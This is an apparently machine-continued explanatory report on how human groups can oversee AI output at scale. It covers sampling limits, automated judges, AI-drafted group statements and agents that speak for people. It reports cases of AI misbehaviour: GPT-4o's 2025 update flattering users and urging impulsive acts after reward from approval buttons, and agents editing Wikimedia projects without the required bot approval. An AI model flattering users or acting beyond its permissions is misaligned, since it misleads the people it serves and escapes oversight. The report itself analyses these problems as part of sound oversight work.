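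The load on each reviewer doubled. The percentages understate the change because the later ones apply to a much larger total. If the rows cover the same months, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (from 11% of the original total to 32% of a total 3.1 times as large). The number with a written comment rose by about two thirds, little more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give and to have approved the rest without comment.

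It is less clear that this did any harm. The share of changes later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have found few problems. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its engineers chose when to adopt the tools, so the estimate of AI's effect on their productivity is uncertain. The figures on who reviewed what are simple counts that don't depend on that estimate.

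Peer review of scientific papers may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues without measurements that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a whole cycle. His more useful point is that reviewers have lost a shortcut that saved them time. They used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful work, but AI has made such prose easy to produce. Chatbot answers have always been fluent, so their reviewers never had that shortcut.

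### What a random sample can show

Reviewers can estimate how often a system breaks a rule by checking a random sample of its outputs. If 1% of outputs break the rule, a sample of 20,000 will contain about 200 violations, and the estimated rate will have a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points. That margin is practically the same whether the system produces a million outputs a day or a hundred billion, because it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the fraction of outputs sampled.

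Rare failures are a different matter. Suppose the reviewers find no violation at all in their 20,000 outputs. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^20,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20,000) ≈ 3/20,000 = 0.015%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A company could truthfully announce that a thousand members of the public had checked 20,000 answers and found nothing wrong, even if 0.015% of its system's outputs broke the rules. At a billion outputs a day, that would be 150,000 violations daily.

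A failure that occurs once per million outputs would happen about 1,000 times a day in this system. The chance that the day's sample contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^20,000, or about 2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the reviewers would need to check about 3 million outputs, which would take 150 days. By then the failure would have happened about 150,000 times, and the company might well have replaced the model.

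These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of violations, a majority of five catches about 68%, and the upper bound rises to about 220,000 a day. At the same 60% rate, it would be more efficient to have one person read each output and call in the other four only when that person objects. The group could then read nearly 100,000 outputs a day, and finding no violations among them would lower the upper bound to roughly 50,000. But a single reader may not belong to the group that would notice an insult.

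The rule of three can also help a group decide what it can safely stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends completing about 3/q audits without finding an error before claiming that a kind of task needs no review, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the town council would accept one wrong answer in 1,000, its residents need to check about 3,000 answers in a row without finding an error. They need a separate 3,000 for each kind of question, since correct answers about parking fines are no evidence about eviction deadlines.

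### Looking where trouble is likely

Reviewers are more likely to find a rare failure if they use risk-based sampling, which means reading more of the outputs that are likely to be bad. Suppose software marks 1% of the billion outputs as risky, for example because they mention medicines or self-harm, and that 1% contains half of the 1,000 cases of a one-in-a-million failure. The failure then occurs once in every 20,000 risky outputs. If reviewers spend the whole day on those, their chance of seeing it rises from 2% to 63%.

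The bias is that risky outputs are not typical. Suppose the reviewers read 10,000 risky outputs and find 100 violations, then read 10,000 of the others and find one. Dividing 101 by 20,000 suggests a violation rate of about 0.5%, or 5 million a day. Weighting each part by its real share of the total gives a very different answer:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.02%, or about 200,000 a day.

The unweighted figure is 25 times too high. Even the weighted figure is imprecise, because half of it comes from a single violation among the ordinary outputs, and another sample of the same size could easily contain none or four. Risk-based sampling is therefore good at finding examples of known problems but worse at measuring the total. Software trained on past failures to identify risky outputs will also tend to mark new kinds of failure as safe, so some of the sample should always be random.

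Telling reviewers that an item is low-risk can make them careless. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which reviewers checked briefs that contained figures. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so people may behave differently. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. Organisers can avoid this carelessness by mixing risky and ordinary outputs and hiding the risk scores from reviewers.

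User reports are the other low-effort way to find failures. Their number grows with use, and they come from people who know things that no outside reviewer does, such as what a letter from their landlord said. But users report only what they notice and dislike. If one person in five complains about a rude answer and one in a hundred about a wrong deadline, equal numbers of each failure will produce 20 times as many complaints about rudeness. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with fraud has no reason to report it.

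Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how hard such figures are to interpret. The centre, which settles disputes between users and social media platforms under EU law, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken, so 59% is not the platforms' overall error rate. Eligible cases also rose ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, but growing awareness of the centre would explain that at least as well as worse decisions by the platforms.

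### Precedent and the Oversight Board

A body that judges every complaint separately needs more staff as complaints increase. Courts partly avoid this through precedent, where the ruling in one case settles later cases like it. Meta's Oversight Board works similarly. Meta set it up in 2020 to review the company's decisions on which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, so it is an expert panel rather than a citizens' panel.

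In 2022 users sent the Board nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it published 12 case decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. It decided more than 50 cases the following year, partly by adding a shorter format, but most people who appeal still don't get a ruling. The Board is also slow, as its rules allow about 90 days for a standard case and up to 30 for an urgent one. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) mentions one expedited decision, on the violence after Venezuela's election.

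Two of the Board's rulings show how one case can affect many posts. The first concerned a clip of President Biden, edited without AI to make him look like a paedophile. In February 2024 the Board agreed that Meta could leave the clip up, because Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made video of people saying things they had never said. But the Board called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling manipulated media more widely. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much broader range of AI-made pictures, video and audio. The change affected far more material than any panel could have examined, but the ruling came about nine months after the clip appeared.

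The second ruling, in July 2024, dealt with AI-made nude images resembling two women in public life, one Indian and one American. A user had reported the Indian image, but Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it. The user's appeal was closed the same way, and Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case. Meta had already put the American image in a bank of forbidden pictures, which lets software find and remove copies without a new human decision once the company has noticed the first one. Meta told the Board that it had added the American image because of media reports, and the Indian image had received no such coverage.

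The method suits pictures better than chatbot answers because a chatbot can give a thousand tenants the same wrong deadline, worded differently each time. Someone must then decide whether each new answer is close enough to the old one, though automated judges may be able to do this.

The Board also has less power over broader decisions. Meta has committed to following its rulings on individual posts, but the recommendations that could change how Meta treats millions of other posts are only advice. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this number is weak evidence on its own of how much the Board has changed at Meta. In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board (2025) says it received its most detailed data so far on how its work affects users.

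### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors rely on general rules that they can enforce quickly. They are self-selected, like the raters on Community Notes, but they also write the rules, and no company has to approve the result.

English Wikipedia reached its present rule in stages. In August 2025, editors allowed administrators to delete obviously machine-written and unchecked contributions without the usual week of discussion (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*). In November 2025, they adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using large language models to write new articles from scratch. Many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

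Wikipedia editors found it hard to agree on a stronger rule. According to one administrator cited in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), contributors wanted change but found earlier proposals either too vague or too rigid. Meanwhile, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a description of editors as "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI text. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a rule against using AI models to generate or rewrite article content, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Quartz.

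There are two main exceptions. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models lets editors use a model's suggestions for improving their own writing, after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* describes the other, which allows translation by people fluent enough to check the result. By October 2026, the policy also ruled out AI-generated images and comments, with a few exceptions, according to *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026), a post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog.

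Only forty-two people voted on this rule for one of the world's most widely read websites. Nobody chose them to represent its readers, but they would have to enforce the rule. An editor can now remove a long AI-written passage by showing that a machine wrote it. Previously, the editor might have had to show which statements in it were wrong.

It can still be difficult to tell whether AI wrote an article. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, which volunteers wrote for one another, cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell about 90% of the time. If 15% of new articles were AI-written and such a person were 90% accurate on both kinds, they would correctly mark 135 of every 1,000 articles as AI and wrongly mark 85. Nearly four in ten of the marked articles would therefore be written by people. The guide sensibly warns against acting on writing style alone.

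The volunteers therefore look for other evidence. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up, describes the steps. An editor starts from a suspicious sentence, checks whether the cited source supports it, and looks through the same author's other recent additions. Editors can take cases they can't finish to a public noticeboard. Administrators decide on fast deletion, and a high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify it. In one article about a beetle, an AI-written passage cited German and French sources that were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different species.

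Cases like the beetle are slow to check. Ellia Lebleu, a founder of the clean-up project, says in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* that invented references have become much rarer because models can now find real sources, but that citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". An editor can spot an invented book in seconds but has to read a real one to see whether it supports the text. Better models may therefore make each article take longer to check, even if the number of bad articles stays the same.

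Nobody knows how well the rule works. Lebleu says that Pangram's detection software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025, and 15 or 16% in early 2026. She thinks the fall could come from the new rules, or from models that have become better at avoiding detection. The full ban took effect only in late March, so much of any effect may come from the earlier rules. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff) flagged over 5% of new English articles in 2024, but it used different detectors, so comparing its figure with Pangram's doesn't reliably measure growth.

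Even with detection tools, volunteers' time limits how much AI output they can review. According to Diff's *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026), a new editor tries to add AI-written text to English Wikipedia about every thirty minutes. One volunteer has built a tool that flags edits whose summaries look machine-written. About 55% of its flags are false alarms, so editors have to check more than two for each real case. The tool's maker considers this good enough for deciding what to look at first, and doubts only whether enough editors have the time and energy to act on the flags.

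Smaller editions have far fewer people. Gujarati Wikipedia serves a language with fifty million speakers, and has 30,000 articles, three administrators and 84 editors active in a month. It could quickly adopt the English rule, but it has far fewer people to enforce it. The rules also differ between editions. UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI* reports a similar ban, while guidance on the Russian edition does not go as far as a ban, but calls for caution, manual checks and disclosure.

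Such rules work mainly on people who know and care about them. Most flagged submissions come from new editors, and the messages that welcome them now include the rule. Software agents may ignore it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that the foundation believes OpenAI's agents made without the community approval that bots need. Nearly all of these edits were tests on practice pages.

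### Which work grows with volume

The table shows what would happen to different kinds of oversight if a system's output rose tenfold and its quality stayed the same.

| Task | Work after a tenfold rise in output |
|---|---|
| Checking every output | Ten times as much |
| Handling user reports and appeals one by one | About ten times as much |
| Estimating the rate of a common failure | The same |
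| Finding a failure that occurs once per million outputs | The same sample of about 3 million, but ten times as many failures before reviewers find one |
| Finding a failure that happens ten times a day, however busy the system is | Ten times as much |
| Setting a rule | About the same, unless new uses raise new questions |
| Enforcing the rule by hand | About ten times as much |

Adding people to a group does little for tasks that grow with the volume of output. *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (McKinney and Chwalisz, 2025) distinguishes "scaling out", having more people deliberate, from "scaling deep", giving the deliberation more influence on decisions. For AI output, influence matters much more than the number of people. Even a million reviewers, working at the rate assumed above, would cover only 2% of a billion outputs a day. A rule applies to every output if the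 developer has to adopt it and can train the model to follow it. A random sample of 20,000 outputs a day is easily large enough to show whether the model commonly breaks the rule, but far too small to catch rare failures, some of which may be the most dangerous.

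## Using AI to extend a group's judgement

When a thousand reviewers can read only one in 50,000 of a system's outputs, the rest go unjudged unless software judges them. An automated judge predicts how a group would rate outputs that its members have not seen. Other tools condense what hundreds of people wrote into a few sentences, or send an AI agent to a discussion in a person's place. All of these tools substitute a prediction for what a person would have said, and the prediction tends to be least reliable for people with unusual views.

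### Simulated juries

A classifier trained on merged ratings learns the view of the largest group. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed letting the user decide whose views count. Their system judges whether online comments are toxic, and works in four steps:

1. It starts from comments that many people have labelled, with a record of each labeller's gender, race, politics and so on.
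2. A model learns to predict how each of those people would rate a comment they have never seen, much as a film site predicts what a subscriber will like.
3. The user fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men, a quarter of them Black.
4. The software draws labellers who fit the seats, predicts their ratings of the new comment and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of these averages.

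The user can also see how each simulated juror voted, and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

The makeup of a jury can decide whether an answer is released. Suppose a town council uses a jury of 12 to screen its chatbot's answers about housing. The jurors rate each answer's harm from 0 to 4, and the council withholds any answer with an average rating above 2.5. If tenants would rate an answer 3.5 and other residents would rate it 1.5, the average is 1.8 with two tenants on the jury, so the council releases the answer, but 2.7 with seven tenants, so the council withholds it.

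Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times as many seats as the dataset implicitly did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as many. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier, which gives the same answer for everyone.

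A changed verdict is not necessarily better, and extra seats on the jury do not add people to the dataset. If only three blind people had labelled comments, every jury with two blind members would draw on those same three. Simulated jurors also cannot exchange reasons, so the method extends a crowd's ratings but not a panel's deliberation.

Whoever chooses the jury's members has a lot of power. A critic can show how fragile a verdict is by finding the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse it, but a company could use the same method to find a jury that approves its product. A citizens' panel could prevent this by publicly setting the jury's make-up before anyone sees the results.

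### How closely automated judges match people

Most automated judges are simpler than a simulated jury. A developer gives a language model a rule and an output and asks for a verdict, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec Ranker. This works fairly well when the rule is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable patterns in chatbot answers, six people checked whether particular answers broke particular rules. The automated judge agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.7% and 88.9% of the time), and chance would have produced about 54% agreement in both cases. This comparison covered only 90 answers.

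Predicting what a particular person thinks is much harder. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions on it. The researchers gave general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries and asked for the same ratings. None of the models' ratings correlated with people's above 0.4. A small model trained on 3,600 of the human judgements reached about 0.48 and took 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the others took more than eight.

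Some of the remaining gap may be noise in the human ratings. Only one person rated each item from each standpoint, so it is unclear how well even a perfect judge could have done. The test judgements also covered the same ten questions as the training judgements, so the 0.48 is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new question.

AI judges generally do worse on new kinds of case. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of AI judges that rate the same item differently on different runs, found that how well a model can replace human judges varies greatly between datasets. Newer and larger models generally did better, but on one dataset the best performer was an older system trained on examples from it. The town's residents would therefore have to test an AI judge separately on each kind of question, as they would the chatbot itself.

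Using several judges does not solve this if they share a bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four automated judges with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions that lacked some necessary detail. The stricter of two independent clinicians thought 52% of the answers handled the uncertainty properly. All four automated judges were more lenient, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The gap would be smaller against the other clinician, but a company that relied on these judges would still probably have overestimated how safe its answers were.

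The usual way of testing judges can also hide how they treat minorities. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, each group is unanimous, and the two groups disagree about one output in four. A judge that always sides with the larger group will match the majority label every time and agree with raters 95% of the time on average, but the smaller group will consider it wrong about every output on which the groups disagree.

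*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with individual people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for deciding whether a model judge can replace human raters, simulated two groups with different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller one rarely did. When the human raters hardly agreed, even a judge that answered at random could pass. The paper therefore advises against using the test where agreement is very low, which rules out some of the most contested outputs. It also offers versions of the test that check each perspective separately. A citizens' panel should insist on these before a company uses a judge in the panel's name.

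### The Habermas Machine

A judge needs something to rate, but people who deliberate on rules have to produce a text. The Habermas Machine drafts one for them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and published their experiments in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works with groups of up to five people:

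1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule under which a draft that would beat every other in a two-way vote always wins.
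5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, and they vote again.

The whole exercise takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants never speak to one another, which spares them social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust.

People endorsed the machine's statements more than human mediators' statements, and the groups became less divided. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to these results. A fairly small model trained on people's actual rankings also predicted their rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model did, which fits the evidence on automated judges.

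The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. This may be because a lone dissenter in a group of five is a fifth of the group and gets a second chance to object. A lone dissenter in a group of a thousand might not get the same extra weight.

The machine looks for agreement but does not check facts. If all five participants believe that a chatbot remembers everything it reads, their statement may well repeat the mistake. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a large group might produce a short, bland text that offends nobody. A rule that a chatbot should be "balanced and helpful", for example, would give a developer little guidance.

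### Five statements for a hundred people

A group that disagrees may be better served by several statements than by one. Voting theory has a minimum standard for choosing them, called justified representation. If k statements are to represent n people, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement has a claim to be represented. With 100 people and five statements, such a group needs at least 20 people.

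For example, suppose 100 residents vote on possible rules for the council's chatbot, and the council will publish five. Eighty residents approve of the same five rules about short, polite answers. The other 20 are tenants, who approve only of a rule that every deadline must come with a housing adviser's phone number. If the council publishes the five most popular rules, the tenants get none they approve of, although they are a fifth of the group. Justified representation requires the council to replace one of those five with the tenants' rule.

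The guarantee is modest, since it applies only to groups of at least 20 tenants who want the same thing. A group also loses its claim if any member approves of anything on the list. If one of the 20 tenants also likes polite answers, for example, the council can publish its original five rules.

The list may also misrepresent how common each view is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a summary that gives each view one statement of equal length satisfies the standard. *Balanced* justified representation corrects this by assigning an equal number of people to each statement. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

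In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use language models to write a list of new statements that meets the balanced standard. One model writes a statement for a set of people, and another predicts how well each person would think it captured their view. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure looks for the statement that would best satisfy 20 of them, judging by the least satisfied of the 20. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

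The researchers tried this on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements and showed them to a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is a strong result for such a divisive subject. But most Americans have heard the main positions on abortion many times, and five statements may represent people less well on a new question, such as when an AI agent should be allowed to spend its user's money.

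The mathematical guarantee assumes that the models write and predict perfectly. In a sequel that shares the main title *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out what happens when the models make errors. If the writing model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, the guarantee protects groups of 25 instead of 20. Errors in predicting people's opinions weaken it further. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, which is reassuring, but an organiser has to measure the errors to know which groups it still covers.

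Five conflicting statements may show a developer what the public thinks more accurately than a single compromise would, but somebody still has to decide what rule the chatbot will follow.

### Whose opinions get lost

Models that summarise without such a guarantee tend to favour the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. The researchers used their own automated judge, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with people's. That is too low to trust the judge on a single summary, though many of its errors should average out over a large test.

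Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that minority views are often also scarce in models' training data. A model may therefore write fluently about a common complaint but reduce an unfamiliar one to a vague phrase.

The selection rule matters even when no model rewrites anything. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared ways of picking a few opinions from real online discussions. They found that no method was best on every democratic criterion, and they warn that methods which look for consensus may erase minority voices. The bridging algorithms behind Community Notes, which also look for consensus, are a reasonable choice for a note that both sides have to accept, but a poor way to find out what a disaffected 10% of the public wants.

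People also make unrepresentative selections. At Meta's Community Forums and similar events, a moderator picks the few participants' questions that the experts have time to answer. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) compared moderators' choices at past events with questions that a program selected from the participants' own and with new questions written by a language model. Both alternatives generally represented participants better than the moderators' choices did. Neither was consistently better than the other, so an organiser might prefer to use the participants' own questions, which people can recognise as theirs.

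In this audit, the researchers did not ask participants which questions they preferred. They assumed that people want questions worded similarly to the ones they proposed, and they compared the methods using the same score that the selection program was designed to optimize. A moderator may also have had good reasons that the score does not measure, such as dropping a question because an expert had already answered it.

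### Agents that speak for one person

An AI agent that represents a person can argue on their behalf as well as vote. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google DeepMind in which an agent interviews a person about AI policy and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. After each round of messages, a separate model redrafts the group's policy.

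The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents, acting on behalf of simulated people, drafted rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems. Every discussion ended as early as it could, because the simulated people were easily satisfied with general wording. The researchers then switched to a task with winners and losers, dividing a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and protecting people's ownership of their data.

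In 5,947 further simulated discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions at random. They measured each person's influence by how much the final budget overlapped with the one that person wanted:

overlap = 100 − ½ Σ |wanted share − final share|.

If someone wants shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the group settles on 25% for each, the differences add up to 40 percentage points and the overlap is 80%.

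People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers also helped, especially without exaggeration. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those built on Mistral Large did worst. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

These effects threaten political equality. People who know the tricks or can use a better model gain influence, and others lose it. Organisers could remove some of the advantage by giving every agent the same model and the same word limit, and by varying the order of speakers. Cooperativeness is harder to regulate, because someone who would lose their home under a proposal has good reason to be stubborn.

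Anthis and colleagues then tested the system with 746 American adults, who each took part in three processes in random order. In one, an agent represented them; in another, they joined the discussion themselves; and in the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. The table shows how much participants preferred each of the first two processes to the third, in standard deviations.

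| Measure | Agent's lead over single AI | Own participation's lead over single AI | Share of the gap that agents closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasise the 68% and 82% figures. The two other satisfaction measures, calculated here from their published figures, are less favourable to agents. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and average scores out of 10 were 7.6 for direct participation, 6.9 for an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. On fairness, the difference between taking part and having an agent could be due to chance.

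Taking part meant joining a discussion with four AI agents that played invented characters, and no other people. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the agents. The study therefore did not compare discussion with agents to an ordinary human discussion. When the researchers asked participants to imagine that comparison, they were evenly split.

People also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by 13.9 percentage points on average instead of 15.4. An absent person can reconsider their views only by reading about the discussion afterwards. Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that it "was steamrolled". Those with less cooperative agents were keener to be represented, so a company that sold such agents would have a commercial reason to make them less cooperative.

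Outside experiments, the public platform *Habermolt* had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents by May 2026. Most agents joined discussions on their own initiative, using stored information about their users. Their opinions were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 means identical), although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words. Agents with more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents were probably expressing the underlying model's usual view in their users' names.

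Users could correct anything their agents had written, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform revised an opinion. We cannot assume that the other 83 approved of everything. In the DeepMind study, people judged their agents immediately after an interview on the same topic, which may partly explain why they felt better represented.

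Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could be most useful on technical subjects, or where a company or government cannot share confidential information with the public. People would also find it hardest to tell whether their agent had done a good job in these cases. A person who is not allowed to see the evidence cannot judge whether it justified the agent's change of position.

### Who checks a summary of 1,000 opinions?

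If 1,000 residents each write 100 words about the council's chatbot and a model condenses them into a one-page statement, checking it thoroughly means reading all 100,000 words, which takes about seven hours. Tessler and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether such a statement includes opinions that the model invented. Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing on the page shows that an opinion is missing.

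A model used to check another model's output also needs checking. *Habermolt*'s developers used two automated judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to compare ways of writing a group's statement. The OpenAI judge rated statements written with an instruction to be specific as more representative of users than a standard version in 26% of clear verdicts, while the Anthropic judge did so in 87%. Only the users could have settled which judge was more accurate.

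One proposed remedy is task decomposition, which splits a job into pieces small enough for a person to check. Tessler and colleagues imagine dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in batches of ten, and then combine the ten results. Nobody would need to compare more than ten short texts with one statement, and each resident could check what had happened to their own table's view. The supporting evidence is indirect. In 2021, Wu and colleagues used a similar method to summarise whole books with a model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time, but summarising a book does not involve combining the views of a thousand people who disagree.

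Dividing people into tables can also silence a minority. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents are tenants who agree with each other. If the final text had five statements, they would proportionally have a claim to one. But if they are spread evenly across the 100 tables, each table has two tenants and eight others who can outvote them. Their view could then be dropped at every table before the second stage begins. Letting each table send forward two or three statements would reduce this risk but give people more to read.

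A second remedy is AI-assisted critique, in which a model points out possible faults and a person decides whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they had such help. Confirming that a summary left out opinion 412 takes a minute, while finding the omission unaided might take hours. Some researchers propose also having models criticise each other's criticisms or debate, and Tessler and colleagues consider the early evidence promising. But a critic that shares the summariser's blind spots will miss the same faults, as the four lenient medical judges suggest. Finding more flaws also does not show how many remain.

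People therefore still need to check some of the work without AI help. For a summary, an organiser could ask 100 randomly chosen participants whether it includes their view. If the summary omits an opinion that 50 of the 1,000 residents hold, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of them will be in the sample. For an automated judge, people can rate a random sample of outputs before seeing its verdicts, and use the differences to correct its overall figure:

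corrected pass rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose an AI judge passes 72% of all outputs. On a sample of 400, it passes 70% and people pass 52%. Subtracting that 18-point gap from 72% gives a corrected rate of 54%, with a margin of error of about four points if people and the AI judge disagree on 22% of the sample. The correction applies only to the total, and many individual verdicts will still be wrong. The organiser should repeat the calculation for each group of raters to find out whose judgements the AI judge gets wrong most often.

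Random audits have better support than the other remedies because they rely on ordinary sampling rather than on another model's ability. The abortion trial was one such audit, in which a new sample of people rated the statements. An audit protects the public only if someone independent chooses the sample and publishes the results. Otherwise, a company could write the summary of what people want from its model, supply the judge that applies it, and report that both work well.

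How much checking a text needs depends on what it is for. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that AI summaries of public opinion should help people understand themselves and one another, and should not produce binding decisions. They say a group has no single will for a model to discover, because every method of combining opinions builds in choices about what counts as representative. Enríquez and colleagues similarly want AI to support human deliberation without replacing it.

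A group using AI can do more than give advice. The Habermas Machine's participants ranked the drafts themselves, and a thousand residents could read a one-page rule in a couple of minutes and vote on it. If they approve the final wording, the rule has their authority even though a model drafted it. They would also need a way to reject the text and propose another, since a vote on a single draft leaves most of the power with whoever controls the model.

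## When a system behaves unexpectedly

Random audits can show a group how a system usually behaves, but when a system suddenly starts causing harm, somebody has to notice the problem, diagnose its cause, decide what to do and stop the behaviour. If the council's chatbot began giving tenants wrong eviction deadlines, a tenant might notice, an engineer might trace the error to a new version of the model, the head of housing might decide to switch the feature off, and a technician would do it. These jobs need different information and take different amounts of time, so a group can be good at one and bad at another.

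| Task | What a panel or crowd can see | Time it needs | Power it usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Users see public posts and their own conversations; a panel sees what the organiser shows it | Hours to days for a large crowd | Complaining in public |
| Diagnosing | Symptoms only, unless the company opens its logs and training records | Weeks or months | None without a right of access |
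| Deciding | The harm, and whatever evidence the company supplies | At least a weekend for a panel, unless it has agreed a rule beforehand | Advice, unless a law or contract makes its decision binding |
| Stopping | Whether the public behaviour changes afterwards | Minutes, for whoever holds the controls | None directly; people can only stop using the product |

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

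In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Those people's approval was part of the cause. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users approve of the candid answer 60% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. If users' approval has weight w in the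 combined score, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w,

which is true for any w above 0.4. A developer could raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing which answer wins, and then tip the model over with one more small increase.

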